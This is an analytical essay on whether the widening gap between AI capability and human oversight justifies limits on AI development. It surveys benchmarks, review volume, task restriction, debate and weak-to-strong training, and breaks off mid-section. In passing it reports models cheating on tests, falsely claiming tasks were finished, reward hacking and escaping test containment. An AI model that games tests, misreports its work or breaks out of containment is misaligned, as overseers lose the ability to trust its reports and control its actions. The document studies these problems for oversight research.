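# Whether the Capability Gap Between AI and Its Overseers Justifies Special Limits on AI Development

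## The capability gap and the two conclusions drawn from it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now build systems whose work the people responsible for them cannot fully check. These systems, which engineers call agents, take a goal in ordinary language, make a plan, write and run code, and operate other software for hours with little human input. An overseer is the person, team or second AI system that checks this work and can correct or halt it. The capability gap is the difference between what an AI system can do and what its overseers can understand, check and stop. People who expect this gap to grow draw two opposing conclusions. Some think builders can keep control by choosing the systems' tasks carefully and getting better at checking. Others think a growing gap will defeat any checking, so law or international agreement must limit AI development itself.

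The worry dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published an article in *Science* on the moral and technical consequences of automation. One of his examples was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned from experience and came to beat Samuel. Wiener argued that even if people can in principle understand and criticise a machine, they may do so too late to help, because the machine acts fast and they think slowly. He was disputing a common view that makers stay in command because a machine can do only what its maker has put into it. He concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the purpose they really have.

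### Skill, checking and volume

Three different things go under the name of a capability gap, and they call for different remedies.

A skill gap exists when the system finds what the overseer could not have found. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, gives an example in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of AI companies. She writes that current agents discover and exploit weaknesses in real software on two security tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym. A skill gap alone is fairly mild. A security engineer who would never have found the weakness can still run the attack on a test machine and see whether it works. In many other kinds of work, too, confirming an answer is easier than finding it.

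A checking gap, where the overseer cannot tell a good result from a bad one, is worse. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) describes a modest version at OpenAI, where researchers supervise agents closely because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial correction. This can happen even when the overseer is no less skilled than the AI. For example, a tired reviewer can miss a fault in code that he could easily have written himself.

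The volume gap means that the system produces more than people can read, even if each piece is easy to judge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour; as late as June 2026, the agents' total had been below the humans'. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that by October the average researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, eleven times the figure for May. The 3.1 and 5.7 figures have different denominators, so the rise from one to the other is not a growth rate. If reading an agent's work took a fifth as long as doing it, a researcher would need more than a full workday to read each day's 5.7 workdays of output.

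The volume of AI output can also weaken people's ability to check it. People who face too much output skim it, and those who stop doing the work themselves gradually lose the knowledge that let them spot errors.

### A formula and its two warnings

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways in which AI could contribute to catastrophe, put the gap into a formula:

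G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI in a specified deployment at time t. C_control(t) stands for the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what the AI does. If capability grows faster than control (dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt), the gap G widens (dG/dt > 0). This follows from defining the gap as the difference between the two and, as the two authors point out, is not evidence that capability is growing faster.

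They also warn that a widening gap does not prove that control is lost, and that a constant or narrowing gap does not prove safety. Some invented numbers illustrate this, assuming that control is adequate as long as G is below zero. If an agent that sorts a firm's invoices goes from capability 2 to 4 while control over it goes from 9 to 10, the gap widens from −7 to −6, but it is still well below zero and the firm remains in control. If an agent with the passwords to a power grid starts at capability 8 against control 5, and both rise by one point a year, the gap stays at 3 and the arrangement is unsafe from the start. A narrowing gap may also still be too wide. The formula guarantees only that a gap that starts below the threshold for adequate control will stay below it if the threshold does not change and the gap does not grow.

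The harder problem is that nobody has units for measuring the gap. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think that putting two unrelated indices on a scale from 0 to 1 would make them comparable, and they offer no scale of their own. They also distrust aggregate scores, because a high average can hide one unguarded channel. They advise keeping a separate requirement for each way a system could fail. The claim that the gap is growing is therefore incomplete until someone names the system, its permissions and the harm in question. The gap for the same model can be small if it is only allowed to read files and large if it is allowed to move money.

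C_control also covers only what people could do, and they often do less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) separates three quantities for the case in which AI takes over AI research and development (R&D). Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, including expertise, staff hours and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much actually takes place. The oversight gap is demand minus achieved, so it can grow even when models become no more capable. A company with ten qualified reviewers and good monitoring software has plenty of capacity, but if it lets agents' code through unread in the week before a launch, it has achieved almost no oversight of that code. Chan and colleagues name cost and negligence as reasons why firms fall short in this way. Better management might close a gap of that kind,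 but better research would not.

A named reviewer's approval is largely a formality if she lacks the means to conduct a real review. Sienicki and Sienicki list four requirements: usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the right to intervene, and some way to change what happens next.

Chan and colleagues find that automating AI research could either widen or narrow the oversight gap. Agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can watch them continuously, which no human employee would accept. AI tools may take over some of the checking, and automating routine work may free researchers to do more of the rest. Similarly, higher-level languages let programmers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend, without reading the machine instructions. However, automated research may rest on mathematics that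 no one on the staff knows, companies may employ fewer people who could check anything, and each decision may carry higher stakes if progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues do not say which effects are stronger, and they had little evidence to judge by. For example, it was unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

### How wide the gap is now

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, mostly in software, and run AI agents on the same tasks. They fit a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human duration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human duration at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures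 task difficulty in human hours, not how long the agent runs.

Horizons have grown steeply. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for the last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. The models had begun to solve the hardest tasks in the set, which made the upper limit of their ability hard to measure. METR (2026) had enlarged the set in January to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. Only five take sixteen hours or more, and METR treats any measurement above sixteen hours as unreliable. With so few hard tasks, the estimates are also sensitive to statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake,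 and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

A later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The evaluators noticed the cheating but could not produce a reliable score. Depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating, the model's estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR endorsed neither figure.

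METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The clearest accounts so far are second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, with task length doubling every 3.6 months. The new task set also includes work that calls for judgment, which the models did badly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

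Two cautions apply when using these numbers to argue about the gap. First, horizons vary enormously by domain. METR (2026) reported in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen. Second, METR chose original tasks whose success is easy to verify. They are good for measuring skill but almost useless for measuring a checking gap, because that gap is close to nil on such tasks.

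The developers' own figures are closer to daily practice. Google says half of its new code is AI-generated, a figure Chan and colleagues cite, but this doesn't show who decided what to build. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. According to Infobae, the company uses "led" to mean that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work ran fully autonomously.

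OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains the most detailed data. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. At a success rate of 46%, the agents' work is useful only if an overseer can identify the 54% of tasks that failed.

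Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data and a threshold of 80% success, instead of 50%, to estimate how long a task a researcher could give an AI without checking the work. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, the latter after an upward adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist in the same code may be up to ten times faster. Even so, Naam's estimates are a strong reason not to assume that an AI with a one-week benchmark horizon can do a week's work unsupervised.

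The evidence from open-ended research is similar. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. The agents' automated self-reviews had raised many of the same objections, and the agents had responded by adding caveats. In this case the humans were more skilled than the agents and had no trouble checking their work, though they had also spent months on the same questions.

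Even so, there is evidence that progress is fast. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, benchmark scores grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI doing research work. Employees estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this figure came from interviews and informal polls, and that people remained in control of the process. Outsiders cannot check the central claims because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found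 most informative. Naam also cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

All of these figures measure C_AI, and there is almost no data on C_control. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment (making systems pursue what their developers intend) rose by 77% from January to September. Its median researcher's use of agents, measured at list prices, rose by 62% in the month to October. Both figures measure inputs, and neither shows whether reviewers catch more errors than before. On the published record, the volume gap is well documented and growing, the skill gap is real in some fields and absent in others, and the checking gap, on which most of the argument depends, has hardly been measured.

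### A chess engine, a surgeon and a board of directors

People live with wide capability gaps already, and the familiar cases are a fair test of the definition.

No human can beat the best chess engines, and a grandmaster may not see why an engine's move was good until ten moves later. Yet nobody has lost control of anything because of this gap. Sceptics conclude that capability is not power, and they are right about chess engines. An engine can only propose moves on a board of 64 squares. The rules fix in advance what it may do and what counts as winning, and anybody can recognise checkmate. But an agent with a company's passwords and an internet connection can take actions that no one listed beforehand, in pursuit of a loosely stated goal.

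The patient on the operating table is much worse placed than the chess player. She could not do the operation, cannot judge how well the surgeon does it, and cannot tell him to stop while she is under anaesthetic. Her consent is still reasonable. The definition depends on who the overseer is, and here the overseers are other surgeons and a licensing body, not the patient. The other surgeons have the same training and see his results over many operations, and the licensing body can end his career. He can also feel shame or be prosecuted, and he operates on one person at a time. An AI agent has no licence or career to lose. Its record is also short, because a new version replaces it within months, while a surgeon's twenty years of results are evidence about the same surgeon. The obvious candidates for peers of equal skill are other AI systems, and research on scalable oversight, which tries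 to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems, is partly about whether they can do the job.

Company directors face all three forms of the gap at once. Most could not write their firm's software, tell good code from bad, or read everything a thousand engineers produce in a week. Firms survive this because the engineers check one another, because auditors and customers see the results, and because a scheme against the board would need many people to keep quiet, any of whom might resign or talk. A thousand copies of one model can't be relied on in the same way to check or expose one another, because a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them. Pace also matters, as Wiener argued. A board that meets every quarter can usually still stop a bad project when people are doing the work, but a fleet of AI agents may finish it the same day.

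In other respects, a developer has more control over an AI agent than directors have over an engineer. The developer can record every step the agent takes, put it through the same situation a hundred times, withdraw a permission in seconds and shut it down without notice. The comparison shows that managers who cannot follow the work rely on substitutes for understanding it, and that several of the usual ones, such as independent colleagues, fear of punishment and a human pace, are missing or doubtful in the case of AI. It does not show that AI is unmanageable, given the controls developers do have.

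### The oversight view and the limits view

The oversight view, modelled on the surgeon and the board, holds that a wide gap is no reason to stop building, because control has never required the person in charge to understand everything. On this view, builders should give AI systems work whose results they can check or whose failures they can absorb, and withhold permissions they cannot supervise. They should also improve the checking as the systems improve, with AI doing much of that work. Sienicki and Sienicki describe such an arrangement, in which automated checks, bounded permissions and independent authorisation let people focus on the most consequential decisions. In the formula, C_control can rise along with C_AI because better AI also makes better tools for control. This approach depends on checking improving quickly enough, and on companies turning down profitable tasks when it does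 not.

The case for limits rests on the speed of AI progress and on competition. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, sets out its main premises. AI companies may be close to automating AI research. That could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce more capable AI systems that then do more of the research, and capability could run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The full limits view adds that oversight cannot catch up under these conditions, and concludes that only legal or agreed limits on development will be enough. The statement asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, meaning a deliberate slowing of progress at the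 frontier, and leaves open when anyone should use them. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed with the reservation that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. Defenders of limits have to show that control is likely to fail before overseers would notice, not that it has already failed. For that they need evidence about checking, the area where published figures are thinnest.

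## Keeping control by choosing the AI's tasks

The simplest form of the oversight view is that people can control a system more capable than themselves by giving it only work they can check. The gap depends on a system's permissions as well as its ability, so a builder can narrow it by giving the model less to do, without weakening the model. A model that could run a company's whole network is no danger to the network if it only suggests variable names and a programmer accepts or rejects each one.

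Developers can restrict an AI's work by capping the difficulty of its tasks, splitting hard tasks into steps that people can check, narrowing what the system can access and decide on its own, or limiting its output to what people have time to review. Most of these methods work only if checking takes less skill or time than doing the work, since an overseer who had to redo everything would have no use for the AI.

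### Where checking is easier than producing

A finished sudoku takes a minute to check but may take an hour to solve. Mathematical proof is the clearest example of work that is easier to check than to do. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program verifies that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The person running the program needs no talent for mathematics, and it does not matter how much smarter the AI is, because the program rejects any false step. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted, since a proof that a payment program never crashes does not show that it pays the right person.

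Now suppose that a research director asks the same AI which of two approaches to a disease her laboratory should pursue for the next five years. She can read the AI's plan in an afternoon and find every sentence plausible, but at that point she can judge only how convincing it is. She won't learn whether the plan was good for years, and she may never learn, because the laboratory won't find out what the other approach would have produced.

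*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls tasks like the proof "crisp", meaning that success is verifiable and experts agree on it. "Fuzzy" tasks lack clear criteria. Fuzziness alone is not much of a problem, since people can reliably recognise a picture of a bus without being able to define exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed without good evidence that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Experiments eventually helped physicists correct their mistake, but someone who deploys a dangerous AI system after wrongly judging it safe may not get a chance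 to correct the error.

Some work is harder to check than to produce. A programmer can hide a weakness in one line of code, but a reviewer has to consider everything the code could do before certifying that it has none. Testing can prove that a fault exists, but not that there are none, however many tests the code passes. Unfortunately, safety reviewers mostly need to establish that faults are absent.

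Training also changes which tasks people can reliably check. Developers train models partly on human approval, so, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the errors that survive tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers don't think to look for. One of their examples is an agent that builds a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer's good record of catching errors in an earlier model is therefore weak evidence that they will catch the errors in a newer one.

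### Training on easy tasks, working on hard ones

The strict way to cap difficulty is to assign the AI only easy work. A more ambitious approach is to train it on easy tasks, where people can supply the right answers, and then use it on hard ones in the hope that its performance carries over. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on four sets of questions, which ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones, after training on hard ones, and with no extra training. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

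SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

If a model scored 50% untrained, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy questions would have recovered 80% of the gain from the hard ones. In the experiments, the share recovered was usually between 70% and 100%, in some cases with only ten easy examples in the prompt. It fell as the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On college questions, it was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones.

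Hase and colleagues think that the models had already learned the harder material in their original training, and that the easy examples only got them to use it. If so, the result is encouraging for work that some humans can already do, but much less informative about work that nobody can do. The experiment could not have tested the latter, because someone had to know the correct answers to mark the models' responses. Hase and colleagues name unsolved scientific questions as a case where their findings may not hold. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

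In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) directly used the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one. They trained an evaluator, a second model that scores solutions, on competition mathematics problems of levels 1 to 3, then used it to choose among or improve another model's solutions to problems of all five levels. A small model trained this way scored 34.0% on a 500-problem test, compared with 33.0% for the previous best, which was trained on every level. A larger model reached 52.5% with the evaluator scoring 1,024 attempts at each problem.

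The small model's overall result is less impressive when broken down by difficulty. Training against the evaluator raised the model's score on easy problems from 44.1% to 53.8%, but on hard problems only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of some 260. The better evidence comes from using the evaluator to choose between finished attempts, where its advantage over a simple majority vote was larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

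Both experiments used models far weaker than today's. The main later test, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, also used fairly small models, but it measured difficulty much more finely. Kordi and colleagues took the published results of thousands of models on six sets of questions and applied item response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests. In the version they used, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

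P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. They sorted each set into ten bins by difficulty, trained models on one bin and tested them on the others. Training carried over best to neighbouring bins and less well to distant ones. Over a large enough distance it sometimes left a model worse than it had been with no extra training.

They also found that people's judgments of difficulty are a poor guide to what is difficult for models. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. A manager who caps difficulty by her own sense of it may therefore hand over an "easy" task at which the model fails. For training, however, the human scale is the relevant one, because it determines whether anyone can supply correct answers. Since Hase and colleagues used mostly human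 measures, the later result weakens theirs without overturning it. Together, the experiments support going only a little beyond what people can check.

Another reason to assign tasks well within a system's ability is that its reports on its own work are least trustworthy when the task is too hard for it. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

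### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Instead of keeping the work easy, a company might let people supervise work somewhat above their own level by questioning the system about it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and experts mark the result only at the end, though this study used an answer key instead of experts.

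One group answered specialised exam questions. The other answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question, too little time to read it. With help from a chat assistant that made frequent mistakes, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Cross-examining the assistant evidently works to some extent, since a person can ask the same thing twice, notice a contradiction and discard the answer.

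The experiment used only 100 questions and five people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did better alone than the model did, because including them would have defeated the purpose. That left eight people. Every question was multiple choice with a known answer, and the assistant made mistakes but wasn't working against anybody. Bowkis and colleagues now propose similar experiments on research itself, in which non-experts and AI agents would redo projects completed too recently for the agents to have learned the results.

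### Splitting a hard task into steps

A reviewer who cannot judge a long piece of work as a whole may be able to judge its parts. Part of Sun and colleagues' evaluator worked this way, grading solutions one step at a time. Auditors have long used the same method, checking accounts entry by entry.

However, this approach demands very reliable checking. If a task has 100 steps and the reviewer judges each one correctly 99% of the time, her chance of getting all of them right is only about 37%. A second reviewer whose mistakes are independent of hers would raise that to 99%, as long as either can flag an error. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things, and so do copies of the same model.

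Bowkis and colleagues raise two further problems. The first is that some of the steps will require judgement, such as deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. Splitting still helps if each step is easier to judge than the whole, but it is unknown whether that is true of safety research. The second problem is combining the results. Suppose that ten papers each report that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and the 20% is the chance that this assumption is false, the chance that all are wrong is still 20%. A reviewer who checked every paper flawlessly, given its assumption, but treated the errors as independent would underestimate that chance by a factor of two million. Existing methods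 for splitting tasks, including debate between AI systems, have no good way of handling this.

Not every task can be divided, either. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision among experts instead. No single expert can confirm the answer, but each can rule out some wrong ones. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the heart isn't the cause. These judgments carry less information than correct answers, but experts can give them honestly when they could only guess at the full answer.

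### Bounded services and systems that only answer

Limits on an AI's scope and autonomy reduce the harm that an unnoticed error can do. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that an economy could have superhuman ability in every field without building an agent that pursues goals of its own. It could instead use many services, each doing a bounded job with a fixed budget of time and resources. For example, one service might design a circuit and another might test it.

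In 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more radical approach, called Scientist AI. Their system would explain observations and estimate the probability that a statement is true, but would take no actions. It could help human scientists, and it could also check other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm. However, users can still turn such a system into an agent, for example by asking it which of a thousand actions would make the most money and connecting its answer to a program that carries out that action.

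In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow very capable "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these, such as a chess engine. Commercial incentives work against this proposal. Aguirre himself says the largest companies are racing to build AI with all three properties because it would let companies replace workers outright.

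Limiting an AI to easy tasks can give false comfort if its access isn't also limited, because the ease of a task doesn't indicate how much damage the system could do while performing it. A child could check the work of an agent that deletes duplicate files, but if the agent has rights over the company's entire storage, one badly written rule can erase the company's accounts before anybody looks. The remedy is ordinary security practice, such as giving the agent access to only one folder and keeping deleted files for a month. This solves the problem as long as the barriers hold. In 2026 several AI systems under test reached real networks from environments that were supposed to contain them, and better models will be better at finding such openings. A builder who relies on narrow access therefore has to test the barrier against the system's full ability, even if the task requires much less.

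### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 changes to its software every day, and a proper review of each takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 333 hours, a full eight-hour day for about 42 reviewers. If output doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and the company needs about 333 reviewers. If it still has only 42, each change gets two and a half minutes. The assumed growth, about 2.4-fold in five months, is slower than the elevenfold rise between May and October in the agent-workdays run by OpenAI's average researcher.

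The company could sort the changes by risk. If only one in ten touches anything dangerous, about 33 reviewers could still read all of those properly a year later. But at 8,000 changes a day, software will do the sorting.

The company could also read a random sample. If 5% of changes are faulty, 90 random reviews have a 99% chance of including at least one bad change, enough to reveal a general problem. But if only one of the day's 8,000 changes opens a serious security hole, reviewers who read every eighth change have a one-in-eight chance of seeing it. Sampling is therefore useful for finding common, minor faults but is a poor defence against a rare disaster. Or the company could limit its agents to 1,000 changes a day and give up seven-eighths of what they could produce. Only this last option limits volume in the way the oversight view requires.

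*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied public AI software projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. The likely reason is that reviewers are doing roughly what they always did over far more code, not that they got lazier. If people had written as many comments as before while code grew by 183%, the rate would have dropped to about 35%. The share of changes without detected AI use that got any human review held steady at around 80%, but for accounts that submit changes in bulk it fell below 30% (about 40% counting only projects active throughout).

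Public projects may differ from the closed work of the leading laboratories, where the anecdotal evidence is more worrying. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They conclude, plausibly, that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

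The review arithmetic holds only if the reviewers stay good at their job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when something goes wrong, but without the routine work they lose the practice they need to do so.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized trial of a related effect. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to all of them, and let half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, and the assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The difference was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs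 most. The unassisted programmers had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

Quiz scores seem to have depended a good deal on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write or fix the code for them averaged below 40%. Those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more, close to or above the unassisted group. But these subgroups had only two to seven members each. People also chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were more curious. The trial also tested how well people learn a new skill in about an hour, not whether experienced reviewers lose an old one over several years, which is the problem Bainbridge described and the one that matters more here.

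The two effects could combine over time. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that if companies hire fewer junior programmers, and those they hire learn less, there will later be a shortage of senior people to review the work. It also cites research suggesting that people may not notice their own skills fading.

Defenders of the oversight view can reply that AI also teaches. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, of whom 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond them, and developers reported learning new skills with AI. This is some evidence, but if people can lose skill without noticing, asking them about their own skill is the wrong way to measure it. A company could instead require its reviewers to do some work by hand, as airlines require pilots to practise, but it would have to enforce the rule. In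 an early pilot study for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in a second, about 25% still did after explicit warnings.

### What it costs to turn work down

A company that gives AI only checkable work can still use it for many valuable tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, such as proving a theorem, finding a faster algorithm that gives the same results, or finding a security hole that an engineer can reproduce. Critics of task limits are therefore only partly right that such a company gives up most of what AI is good for because the valuable tasks are the hard ones. It does lose the ability to rely on advice whose quality becomes clear late or never, like the research director's five-year plan, though it can still treat such advice as one opinion among several. This loss is most serious in safety research. Many people hope to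 have AI do the work of making later AI safe, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that this research depends heavily on judgements that people make badly. Under a strict task limit, humans would have to keep making those judgements themselves, and safety research would move at a human pace while the rest of AI research sped up.

Competition is the more serious difficulty. Aguirre describes companies and states that each fear what a rival would do with a lead, and under that pressure a firm that reviews everything falls behind one that does not. Defenders of task limits can answer that carelessness also hurts the careless firm, because unread code breaks and has to be repaired. This is a good answer when the firm itself suffers the harm and the fault shows up quickly, but it fails when the harm falls on outsiders or appears after the product has already won the market. Bodkin and colleagues report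 that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption. He places his company on step 3, where reviews are automatic and people step in only for exceptions, and describes it as "pushing toward 4", where Claude itself starts most agents. No rule stops Anthropic from staying at an earlier step, but its competitors are moving too.

Aguirre concludes that governments will have to enforce the line between tools and autonomous general systems. If he is right, choosing tasks carefully still works as a method of control, but companies will not keep to it on their own. The oversight view would then need some of the legal limits it was meant to make unnecessary.

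## Keeping control by strengthening oversight

Better oversight lets developers safely hand over more work to AI systems. Research on scalable oversight has concentrated on three ways to improve it. Strong systems can argue against each other before a weaker judge, a strong system can train on a weaker one's imperfect answers, or each system that passes inspection can help inspect the next.

### Debate before a judge

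In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Suppose one system says that a long payroll program works correctly, and the other replies that line 4,012 double-pays anyone hired on 29 February. The judge might never have found that line, but she can check the claim by running the program on one invented employee. Each debater gains by finding the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge only has to settle the narrow question on which they end up disagreeing. The method assumes that falsehoods are harder to defend than to expose, and that the opposing debater is able and willing to expose them.

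Recent tests support debate under fairly narrow conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a trial on code and logic tasks whose answers a program can verify. One model proposed an answer and a critic argued against it in front of a weaker judge. The trial compared this with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for its answer unopposed. Debate did significantly better in the three most capable of the five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the judges checked far less often after a critic had spoken, apparently accepting its statements as true.

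A single critique gave most of the benefit in that trial, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a different result for training, where a model learns from an AI judge's verdicts and may learn to win approval without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. When the researchers weakened the judge, adding a critique helped, and letting the first model reply to the critique helped more. With the reply, training under the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge with a critique alone. The results may differ because a model in training keeps adapting to its judge's weaknesses, which gives the reply more to correct.

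People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges became more accurate after a debate, and the gains were larger where confidence was lower. When a single expert argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. For weaker language models, the effect of debate ranged from a significant improvement to a decline. If debate works most reliably with human judges, that is a problem for the oversight view, because AI agents already produce more than people can read.

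### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

The second approach builds the weak overseer's judgement into the training of the strong system. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalization. A weak model labels a set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The student can end up more accurate than its teacher. The usual explanation is the same as for easy-to-hard training, that the student already has the knowledge and the labels only bring it out. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

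PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

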